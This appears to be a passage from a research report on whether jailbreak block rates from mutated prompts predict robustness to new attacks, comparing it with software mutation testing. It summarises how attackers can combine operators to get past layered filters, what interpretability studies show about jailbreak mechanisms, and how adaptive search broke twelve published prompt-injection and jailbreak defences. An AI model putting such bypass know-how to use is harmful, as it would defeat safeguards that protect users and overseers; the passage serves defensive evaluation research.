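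Model Z has the reverse problem. The combination succeeds on the 40 goals where A or B had worked, and on no others. Its average is twice that of each operator, so Bugnot and colleagues would count it as a successful combination if the alterations survived. But a tester who had tried A and B separately would already have found all 40.

Averages still limit how many breakthroughs there could have been, because every breakthrough is also a success for the combination. In the group of pairs with a success rate of 0.76%, the coupling rate for a typical pair would have been about 99% even if every success was a breakthrough. For pairs that succeed more often, the averages allow a much wider range of possible coupling rates.

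Bugnot and colleagues sent each model the single and combined versions of the same 520 requests, so a researcher with their records of individual responses could calculate the rate. The calculation would need a control for repeated tries, because the model's responses and the operators' rewordings vary from one try to the next.

Suppose a model blocks A and B separately on 1,000 goals, but their combination succeeds on 50 of them, giving a coupling rate of 95%. If the tester applies A again and the new prompts succeed on 40 of those 50 goals, most of the combination's successes could have come from trying again. If the new prompts succeed on none, the combination probably made the difference. A fair test would therefore give the single operators as many tries as the combinations.

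The tester also has to decide whether to count prompts in which only one alteration survived. An attacker doesn't care whether both are still recognisable, so a rate meant to predict attacks should include every prompt that keeps the harmful request. A rate calculated only from prompts with both alterations measures something narrower, which is how the operators interact.

### When the attacker chooses the combination

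A coupling rate of 99% would be less reassuring for a defence than for a test suite, because programmers don't choose their faults to escape the tests. Only ten of the 350,982 second-order mutants of Offutt's triangle program escaped his tests. A programmer who made one of those double mistakes at random would have about a 1 in 35,000 chance of making one that escaped, but an attacker who could try them all would find all ten.

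Attackers can search in this way. Suppose a defence has blocked all twelve single operators on a goal, and each of the 132 pairs has a 1% chance of getting through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one pair succeeds is

1 − 0.99^132 ≈ 73%

The outcomes for different pairs of mutations are probably not independent. A defence that recognises the request behind one pair will tend to recognise it behind others, which lowers the chance that at least one pair succeeds. But the attacker can repeat a pair, add a third mutation or use the model's responses to decide what to try next.

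Layered safeguards, such as a wording filter in front of the model, give an attacker another reason to combine operators. Suppose one operator hides the suspicious wording from the filter, but the model still refuses. A second operator would persuade the model, but the filter catches it first. The defence blocks each operator alone, but the two together might get past both layers. Two faults in a program usually escape a test only if they happen to cancel out, whereas an attacker who understands the defence can deliberately choose operators that each remove the obstacle that stopped the other.

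The competent programmer hypothesis also depends on the programmer's goal. We can reasonably expect a program to be close to a correct one because the programmer wanted it to be correct. A competent attacker has no such reason to stay close to a known jailbreak, and has a reason to move away from it if the defence detects it.

Budd and colleagues included an adversary in an early "beat the system" experiment. They gave an expert in mutation testing 11 programs from the testing literature, containing 25 known errors. The expert knew the errors and tried to write tests that killed every non-equivalent mutant but still missed an error. Mutation testing could not guarantee detecting 5 of the 25 errors. By comparison, testing every branch of the programs would have caught only 8.

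For prompts, the equivalent would be to take a known attack and try to build a defence that blocks every mutated prompt in a test but lets that attack through. This would often be easy. If the mutated prompts share wording that the attack lacks, a filter for that wording would be enough. The software expert had a harder job, because killing all the mutants of a program requires tests that check many details of its behaviour.

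Budd and colleagues attributed the five missed errors to their choice of mutation operators. For one error, which involved blank characters in a program that processed telegrams, they suggested adding an operator that would force a tester to try blank text. They had already added an operator for a common misunderstanding about loops after seeing it cause errors in several programs. In both cases, their remedy was a new kind of mutation rather than a longer sequence of existing ones.

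Prompt operators have the same limit. No sequence of GPTFuzzer's operators can split a harmful question into separate pieces, so even a 100% coupling rate for every combination it can make would be no evidence about jailbreaks that split the question.

The coupling rate can also be high simply because the operators produce mutations that are easy to catch. Bybro warns that the coupling effect depends heavily on the operators, and gives the example of mutations that always crash the program. Any test that runs the program would kill them, but it might miss ordinary bugs. Likewise, if every prompt operator made requests more conspicuous, a defence would have excellent block and coupling rates, but an attacker who made a request less conspicuous could still get through.

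## Do different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness in a model?

Two jailbreaks can look very different and still work for the same reason. One might ask the model to play a character while another adds a string of gibberish, yet both might make a harmful request register as harmless inside the model. If most jailbreaks work this way, a defence that fixes the shared weakness could also block new kinds of attack. A high block rate on mutated prompts would then be some evidence of robustness to new attacks, much as tests that catch simple faults in a program also tend to catch complex ones (the coupling effect). But if jailbreaks exploit several separate weaknesses, a defence could fix one and leave the others open.

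Researchers have examined models' internal computations to answer this question. Their conclusions appear to contradict each other, but their results may be compatible.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Researchers often study the hidden state at the end of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

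To find how a model represents harm, researchers average its hidden states for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a *direction*. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number tracks harm. A jailbreak that moves a harmful request from (5, 2) to (2, 6) takes it three quarters of the way to the harmless average along this direction, and also changes the second number, which is unrelated to harm.

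*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers can also use *steering*, which means adding a direction to the hidden states, or subtracting it, while the model runs. If this changes the response, the direction has some influence on what the model does.

A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed, from a model's hidden states. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information that helps predict the outcome, but not that the model uses it.

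### Evidence for a shared mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts on seven open models. For each type that worked well on a model, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change it caused in the model's hidden states. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types had average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for an Italian translation that didn't work as a jailbreak, were much less similar to the rest.

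They then took prompts that had succeeded and subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn, mostly vectors from other types of jailbreak. The table shows the share of these prompts that still worked:

| Model | After subtracting a random vector | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a jailbreak vector without its harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
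| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

Even the vector from an attack that adds meaningless text stopped every prompt on the three models where the researchers tried it.

The last column shows a test of one explanation, that jailbreaks reduce the model's perception of harm. In the two-number example, removing the harm component means setting the first number of the jailbreak vector to zero. The vectors then worked much less well on three of the four models, so the harm component accounts for a lot of their effect on those models. Removing it made little difference on MPT 7B. Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal on most models, but those that lowered it most weren't the most successful. Ball and colleagues conclude that reducing perceived harm is a central mechanism but not the only one.

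The steering results are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they look. Subtracting a jailbreak vector generally moves the hidden state towards harm, which may make a model refuse regardless of how the attack worked. Ball and colleagues found that adding the harm direction made models refuse even harmless questions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of questions too vague to answer. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. One vector can therefore undo many jailbreaks even if they don't all work the same way.

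The similarity scores are also open to interpretation. Joad and colleagues call their directions distinct at typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, while Ball and colleagues treat 0.49 to 0.66 as a sign of something shared.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. The researchers ran four attacks on three open models. One attack searches for a meaningless string to add, another has a language model rewrite the request repeatedly, a third evolves prompts by trial and selection, and the fourth uses templates that people wrote. All four moved the model's hidden states against a direction called the refusal feature, which is the average difference between the hidden states for 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. When the researchers reset that one component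 to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests while removing the feature from the hidden states, so the models had to learn to refuse without it. The training simulated attacks in this way and didn't run any of the four. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on the same data without removing the feature. These are the average success rates of the four attacks on 400 harmful requests:

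| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 26% | 9% |

This is good evidence that a defence against one internal weakness can carry over to attacks that were not used in training. But the evolved prompts still succeeded 28.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, and on Gemma 7B the new training did no better than ordinary training against human-written templates. Some of the prompts that still worked on Llama made it answer in Italian or in slang. Yu, Do and colleagues calculated the feature from ordinary English instructions, and suggest that a more varied set would help.

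### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and included the unaltered requests, for a total of 10,800 attempts. They sent these to five open models and trained three types of probe to predict from the models' hidden states which attempts would succeed.

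The probes did well on attack methods that were in their training data. To test them on new methods, the researchers took the ten most successful, left one out of the training data at a time, and tested the probes on the missing one:

| Model | Accuracy on known methods | Average accuracy on a method left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
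| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Each range covers the three types of probe. Many individual results were below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. The exception was Mistral's Ministral model, which Kirch and colleagues say had no explicit safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that there may be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect.

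Part of the drop may come from the probes learning to recognize which method was used. Suppose one method succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 5%. A probe that could only tell the two methods apart would be right more than 90% of the time by predicting success for every attempt with the first and failure for every attempt with the second. It would have no basis for predicting the results of a third method, because it would have learned nothing about why the first one works. In the experiment, some methods succeeded on Ministral more than 90% of the time, while others almost never worked. The researchers balanced successes and failures across the whole dataset, but that doesn't remove this shortcut.

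The probes had still learned something that affects behaviour. Kirch and colleagues used their most effective type of probe to alter the models' hidden states on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Pushing the hidden states towards what the probe associated with jailbreak success raised average compliance from 21% to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8%. A feature can therefore influence whether a model complies even when a probe for it fails to predict whether a new attack will succeed.

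### What a failed probe shows

The two main studies probably disagree because they asked different questions. Ball and colleagues studied what changes when someone adds a jailbreak to a request, while Kirch and colleagues studied what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. If nearly every jailbreak lowers the harm signal, failed attempts will lower it too, and a probe would have to use something else to tell them from successful ones. The choice of attacks is a less likely explanation, because both studies took many of their jailbreaks from the same earlier collection.

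Probes can also fail on new data because they have learned to detect something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on familiar datasets but fell sharply on new ones, in one case from 99.6% to 13% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still labelled most of them as harmful. When the researchers also reworded the sentences, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied on the phrasing.

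Changing how a probe reads a model can improve the probe's performance on new data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, added a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, then read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. For malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources, this raised the detection score on Gemma 4 12B from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, without changing the model's weights. The experiment was about recognising malicious prompts rather than predicting which would succeed, but it is a reason not to treat a probe's failure as proof that the attacks have nothing in common.

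### Different routes to the same answer

Successful jailbreaks all make a model comply when it should refuse, but they can do this in different ways. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. When they followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, steering along the harm direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at no. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. So a model may comply because it doesn't register the harm, or because it registers the harm but fails to refuse.

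In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks differed in whether they suppressed Llama 3.1 8B's harm signal, its refusal signal, or both. An attack that gives the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, one that rewrites the request suppressed only the harm signal, and one that disguises the request as a programming task suppressed both.

They then trained models to link the two signals, so that either would lead to a refusal. They tested the result on four attacks, including the second and third of those above:

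| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 47% → 6% | 75% → 14% |
| Persuasion | 66% → 1% | 73% → 4% |
| Nested fiction | 25% → 1% | 64% → 1% |
| Disguise as code | 35% → 29% | 42% → 34% |

A tester who used only the first three attacks on Llama would have reported an average block rate of 97% after training and missed that the code disguise still worked on 29% of requests. Chua and colleagues explain that their training can only strengthen an existing signal, and prompts disguised as code produce almost none. When they added a second kind of safety training to Qwen, the code disguise's success rate fell from 34% to 19%, but the success rates of the other three attacks rose to between 23% and 35%.

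Attacks spread over several messages may work through yet another mechanism. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that such an attack tends to keep the model's hidden states in a region associated with harmless text, increasingly so as the conversation goes on. They argue that this helps explain why defences designed for single prompts generally fail against it. Ball and colleagues did not include attacks of this kind, so the shared mechanism they describe may not apply to them.

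These results are consistent with many attacks, but not all, exploiting the same weakness. If so, a high block rate on mutated prompts is better evidence that a model will block a new attack when that attack suppresses the same signals as the mutated prompts.

A tester with access to a model's hidden states could check this directly, but most developers of commercial models don't give outsiders that access, so this research relies on open models. The models that Ball, Kirch, Yu and their colleagues tested had at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Chua and colleagues also tried their defence on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, where it reduced the code disguise's success rate from 69% to 24% and the other three attacks' success rates to below 1%. Even that model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has shown that the strongest commercial models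 have the same internal structure.

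## How well do mutation scores in software predict the detection of real faults?

Testers who can't see inside a model can still check a block rate by comparing it with the results of other kinds of attack. Software researchers have made the equivalent comparison for mutation scores since the 1990s. They collect bugs that programmers actually made and check whether the test suites that kill more mutants also detect more of those bugs. They have found a real but incomplete relationship, and they disagree about its strength.

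### One program from the European Space Agency

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with 38 real faults that people had found while testing or using Space, a program of 5,905 lines. They made 11,379 mutants by changing constants and operators, negating conditions and deleting statements, and ran every tenth one. They then drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585 tests.

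Test suites killed a median of 75% of the mutants and detected a median of 76% of the real faults. The gap was much wider on seven smaller programs where engineers had planted faults by hand. There, the suites killed an average of 90% to 99% of the mutants, depending on the program, but detected only 63% to 93% of the planted faults.

Andrews and colleagues concluded that the planted faults were unrealistically hard to detect. The engineers who planted them meant them to be realistic, but the researchers who assembled the set discarded every fault that 350 or more tests detected, about 38% of the total. Jailbreaks written for a benchmark could be unrepresentative for the same reason if the researchers who write them keep only the ones that are hard to block.

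The evidence that mutants match real faults comes from a single program, Space, and the match is only on average. Individual suites killed between 65% and 82% of the mutants but detected between 53% and 97% of the real faults. Two sets of faults can be equally easy to detect on average even if different suites do best on each. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the experiment with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two rates on Space.

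### 357 bugs from five Java programs

In 2014, Just and colleagues used about 230,000 mutants and 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each bug they had a faulty version, a fixed version, and at least one test that passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

The first experiment imitated what developers do when they find a bug. For each bug, it started with a test suite that missed the bug and added a test that exposed it. The bug counted as coupled to mutants if the new test also killed at least one mutant that the old suite had missed. Of the 357 bugs, 262 (73%) were coupled.

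For 73% of the bugs, the old suite had left alive a mutant that a test that detected the bug would have killed. This doesn't mean that a suite with a high mutation score would detect 73% of bugs. A developer who noticed the mutant might have written that test, or a different one that killed the mutant but missed the bug. The effect on the mutation score was also small when the new test ran no code that the old suite hadn't run. Such tests killed only two extra mutants on average, and about 40% of them killed no extra mutants.

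Just and colleagues then read through the 95 uncoupled bugs. For 25 of them, a stronger version of an existing operator would have been enough, and 7 needed a new operator. They could think of no suitable operator for the other 63:

| What was wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The algorithm was incorrect or too simple | 37 |
| The program had extra code that needed deleting | 7 |
| It called a similar but wrong method | 5 |
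| The mistake mattered only in a particular context | 4 |
| It mishandled numbers, for example through overflow | 4 |
| It broke a rule that a library relies on | 3 |
| It contained one specific wrong value | 3 |

More than half of these bugs came from a mistaken approach to the problem. A mutation operator makes a small change to existing code, so it can't easily reproduce this kind of mistake. The nearest equivalent among jailbreaks is an attack that takes a different approach, such as splitting up the harmful question.

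In the second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 suites from automatic test generators to test whether suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect a given bug. The correlation was usually moderate or strong, and on four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation between code coverage and bug detection. But a suite that runs more of the program tends to kill more mutants and detect more bugs for that reason alone. To control for this, they compared suites in pairs, counting only mutants in code that both suites had run.

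This method gives the probability that a suite which detects the bug has a higher mutation score than one which misses it, rather than a correlation coefficient. A probability of 0.5 would mean no relationship. The average for each program was between 0.66 and 0.81, and the difference in scores was statistically significant for 182 of the 194 bugs that the researchers could compare. Mutation scores therefore carry information that code coverage doesn't. At 0.66, though, the suite that misses the bug has the higher score in roughly a third of comparisons.

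### The effect of test suite size

A suite can also do better on both measures simply because it has more tests. In the second experiment, suites from one generator averaged 68 tests, while suites from another averaged 6,929.

Suppose we have 200 suites and one bug:

| Tests in each suite | Mutation score | Suites | Suites that detect the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 50 | 10 |
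| 100 | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 90% | 50 | 40 |

Across all 200 suites, mutation score and bug detection have a correlation of 0.59, and suites that score 80% or more detect the bug four times as often as the rest. But among suites with the same number of tests, those with higher scores are no more likely to detect it, so the score does not help predict detection once the number of tests is known.

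In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues argued that mutation scores correlate with real bug detection largely because both depend on the size of the test suite. They took 231 bugs from Defects4J, the collection that grew out of Just and colleagues' work, and drew thousands of random test suites for each. Mutation scores had a moderate to strong correlation with bug detection when the suites varied in size, but a weak or negligible one when all the suites were the same size. They concluded that size was a confounder that made the two look more closely related than they are. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment and disputes this conclusion.

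Chen and colleagues reply that developers write tests to check the program's behaviour, not to reach a certain number of tests, and that a developer who wants to kill more mutants ends up writing more tests. In that case, a larger suite is part of how mutation testing helps, and holding suite size fixed removes some of the benefit the researcher is trying to measure. The correlations are the same under either explanation, so they can't show which is right.

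Their other objection is statistical. A suite either detects a bug or misses it, and if nearly every suite detects it, no score can have a high correlation with detection. Suppose a fraction p of the suites detect the bug and mutation scores follow a normal distribution. The highest possible correlation is then

r_max = φ(z) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area below it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites detect the bug and 0.58 when 90% do.

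In one bug's pool of 6,068 tests, 23 exposed the bug. A random suite with a tenth of the pool has about a 9% chance (0.9^23) of missing all 23, so about 91% of such suites detect the bug. That limits the correlation to at most 0.56, and Chen and colleagues observed 0.31. With a fifth of the pool, more than 99% of suites detect the bug, which lowers the maximum to about 0.2. The observed correlation was 0.12. A researcher who expected a scale from 0 to 1 would read that as almost no relationship.

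For another bug, which only one test in the pool exposed, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.70 when suite size was fixed and 0.39 when it varied. If size were inflating the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the correlation.

The low correlations are therefore poor evidence against mutation scores, but this doesn't show that the scores are useful. To test that, Chen and colleagues built suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it ran new code or killed a new mutant, and compared them with random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by either rule worked better than choosing them at random. Until a suite had run all the code that the tests could reach, code coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants. After that, switching to mutants detected more bugs than continuing with coverage. Using mutants to choose tests therefore helps beyond just adding more tests, mainly when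 a suite already covers the code well.

Block rates have a similar problem, but the likely confounder is how readily a model refuses. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will block more mutated prompts and more new attacks. If the two rates rose together across twenty models, the reason might be that some models are stricter, even if all of them recognise disguised requests equally well. Measuring how often each model refuses harmless requests would help separate these explanations.

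Whether to correct for a model's strictness depends on the purpose, as it does with suite size. Strictness can count as an advantage if the aim is only to find which model blocks more attacks. But a study of whether mutated prompts test a model's ability to recognise harm should compare models that refuse harmless requests equally often.

### Mutants and high-priority bugs at Google

Google's mutation testing system shows developers individual mutants instead of computing a mutation score. When developers submit a change for review, they see mutants that their tests failed to kill in the changed lines, with at most one per line and seven per file. They can write a test for a mutant or dismiss it as unhelpful.

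*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed 14.7 million mutants from about six years of this work. Developers changed more test code in files where they had seen mutants more often, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between exposure and the average amount changed. In files where developers saw only code coverage, that amount fell slightly with exposure. New mutants also became less likely to survive in files that had been through the process many times, so the added tests were catching more than the mutants that had prompted them. Teams chose whether to use the system, so differences between teams may explain part of the effect, although Petrović and colleagues checked several alternative explanations and rejected them.

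They then looked at 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed. For each bug, they generated mutants on the lines that the fix had changed and looked for one that the tests had missed before the fix but that the tests accompanying the fix killed. They found at least one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. In those cases, mutation testing could have warned the developers before they introduced the bug.

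However, a warning might not have prevented the bug, because the developer would still have needed to write the right test. The experiment also used every mutant the system could make, almost 400,000, whereas a developer sees only one per line. Petrović and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because tests usually catch either all the mutants on a line or none of them.

The 459 uncoupled bugs resembled those in the Java programs. Petrović and colleagues read a random sample of 50 and judged that 14 needed a stronger operator and 13 a new one. They found no obvious operator for the other 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in high-level specifications. They chose not to add more operators because developers who saw too many pointless mutants would probably stop using the system.

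Google's experience suggests that mutants can improve a test suite even if nobody trusts the score as a measure of the suite's strength. A mutated prompt that gets through can be just as useful to a developer, even if the block rate predicts nothing about new attackers, because it is a definite failure to investigate.

### How closely mutants imitate real bugs

A mutant can be coupled to a bug without behaving much like it. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad applied a stricter standard than coupling to 144 bugs from Defects4J. They counted a mutant as a full substitute for a bug only if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. They used 31 operators to make 32,002 mutants, all on the lines that differed between the faulty and fixed versions.

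| Study | Real bugs | What counted as a match | Bugs with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357 | A test that exposes the bug also kills a mutant that other tests missed | 73% |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502 | The tests accompanying the fix kill a mutant that earlier tests missed | 70% |
| Gay and Salahirad | 144 | A mutant makes exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons | 51% |

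About half the bugs therefore had no full substitute, even though the operators mutated the lines that contained the bugs. The share with a full substitute ranged from 27% in a compiler to 60% in a mathematics library. A validity result for one program may not hold for another, and the same could be true of a block rate validated on one model.

Only 10% of the mutants were full substitutes. Another 11% made some tests fail, but none of the tests that expose the bug, and 21% didn't compile. One operator produced 58% of all the mutants, so these percentages mostly describe that operator. Gay and Salahirad also scored each operator by how closely its typical mutant resembled a real bug. They found that dropping the low-scoring operators would remove about 81% of the mutants and still leave a varied set.

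Someone with a collection of real attacks could score prompt mutation operators the same way, then calculate a block rate that gives more weight to the operators that resemble what attackers do.

### Coverage inside a neural network

Researchers have also tried other stand-ins for real faults, including *neuron coverage*, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. It seems like a natural substitute for the code coverage that GPTFuzzer's developers had to do without. A neural network is made of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in a test set. If one input puts only neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron network above the threshold, and another puts only neurons 2 and 3 above it, the coverage is 75%.

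The argument for neuron coverage was that running all of a network's code tests very little, because the network's behaviour depends on numbers it learned in training. Neuron coverage at least varies with the inputs. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images reached neuron coverage of between 57.7% and 83.6%. *DeepXplore* treats this result as a sign that neuron coverage measures how comprehensive a set of tests is.

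Coverage measures for neural networks have not predicted actual failures well. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main result in its title. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that raising neuron coverage made test suites detect fewer defects, use less natural-looking inputs, and push the network towards a narrower range of answers. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several more elaborate coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

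One likely reason is that neuron coverage measures whether each neuron has ever been active but doesn't measure which neurons are active together. Twenty neurons have more than a million combinations of on and off, but two inputs can reach 100% coverage if each activates a different half of the neurons.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) applied coverage measures to jailbreaks in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They first took 200 queries of each of four types: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and similar harmful requests with an adversarial string added. In the early layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hidden states for the two harmful types fell into the same cluster. They had separated by the last layers, while those for the ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together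 throughout.

Some coverage measures were impractical at this scale. Storing the hidden states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, and several measures would have needed the states for all the model's training data. Using feasible measures, Zhou and colleagues built a detector that told jailbreaks from normal queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%. They also propose using coverage to decide which tests to run first and to guide the search for new jailbreaks.

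A coverage measure that detects jailbreaks well may still be a poor measure of how thorough a test is. In the clustering experiment, for example, the attacks contained odd strings that the plain harmful requests lacked, so the clusters may partly reflect the strings. To validate coverage as a measure of thoroughness, researchers would need to check whether sets of prompts with higher coverage reveal more of the weaknesses that attackers later exploit. The measures are also still in dispute. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a coverage measure that Zhou and colleagues had used.

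### What a collection of real attacks would need

There were plausible arguments for both neuron coverage and mutation scores, but researchers came to trust mutation scores more because they compared each measure with failures found independently of it. For mutation scores, this comparison relied heavily on Defects4J and similar collections of real bugs.

To assemble the first version, Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had labelled as bug fixes. They could compile the program before and after the change for 836 of these, reproduce the bug for 437, and isolate the fix from unrelated changes for 357.

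A collection of real jailbreaks would have to meet similar conditions, some of them harder to meet. To reproduce an attack, a researcher needs the version of the model it worked on, and companies often change or withdraw their models. Open models and archived versions would help. Someone would also have to confirm that each attack produced a harmful answer, whereas software tests detect failures automatically.

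Isolating the fix is even harder, because retraining a model to block one attack also changes its behaviour in many other ways. Updating a separate filter is closer to an isolated fix, since the model stays the same.

If researchers had such pairs, they could adapt Just and colleagues' first experiment by sending the same mutated prompts to a defence as it was before and after a developer changed it to block a real attack. If the fixed version blocked some prompts that the old one let through, the attack would count as coupled to mutated prompts. They would also have to send harmless requests to both versions, in case the fix had only made the defence stricter.

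Chen and colleagues suggest a finer-grained measure for software called *probabilistic coupling*, the share of tests killing a given mutant that also detect a given bug. If two tests kill a mutant and one of them detects the bug, the coupling is 50%. The equivalent for prompts would be the share of defences blocking a particular mutated prompt that also block a particular real attack. If 20 defences block the mutated prompt and 12 of those block the attack, the coupling is 60%. That would be a strong result if only 15% of all defences blocked the attack, but would show no predictive value if 60% did. This measure needs results from many defences but no record of how anyone fixed them.

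The attacks must also be independent of the test. For example, checking a block rate from GPTFuzzer against the tool's own seed templates would be circular, because it makes its prompts by altering those templates. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the seeds and operators on a set date and collecting only attacks that appear later. They would still have to remove slight variants of the old templates, or report them separately, because a tool that alters those templates would be expected to do well on them.

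Defects4J contains only bugs that somebody found, fixed and could reproduce with a test, so it may underrepresent bugs that are hard to notice. This bias would probably be worse for jailbreaks, because attackers have a reason to keep working methods secret. Attackers' methods also change, so a coupling rate measured on one year's attacks could be too high for the next year's, and researchers would have to keep adding new attacks and remeasuring the rate.

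## Do defences that block fixed mutations hold against adaptive and human attackers?

Without a collection of real jailbreaks for comparison, researchers can check a defence's published score by attacking the defence with stronger methods. If the defence still does well, the score was a fair guide to its robustness, but if it fails, the score mostly reflected the attacks in the original test.

### Twelve published defences

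Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this for twelve defences published by other researchers and companies. Two are for jailbreaks and ten are for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. If the injection succeeds, the model does the attacker's task, such as sending a message the user never asked for.

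The automated attacks all repeated the same cycle of generating a prompt, scoring the defended model's response, and using the promising attempts to write the next prompts. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or that tells the model to resist | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
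| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tried for StruQ |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% for MELON, every case tried for Data Sentinel |

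Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools such as email and calendars. Keeping MELON's workings secret protected it only a little, since the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked.

Nasr and colleagues also ran one of AgentDojo's fixed attack templates themselves, which allows a more direct comparison. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

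| Defence | Fixed template succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
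| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

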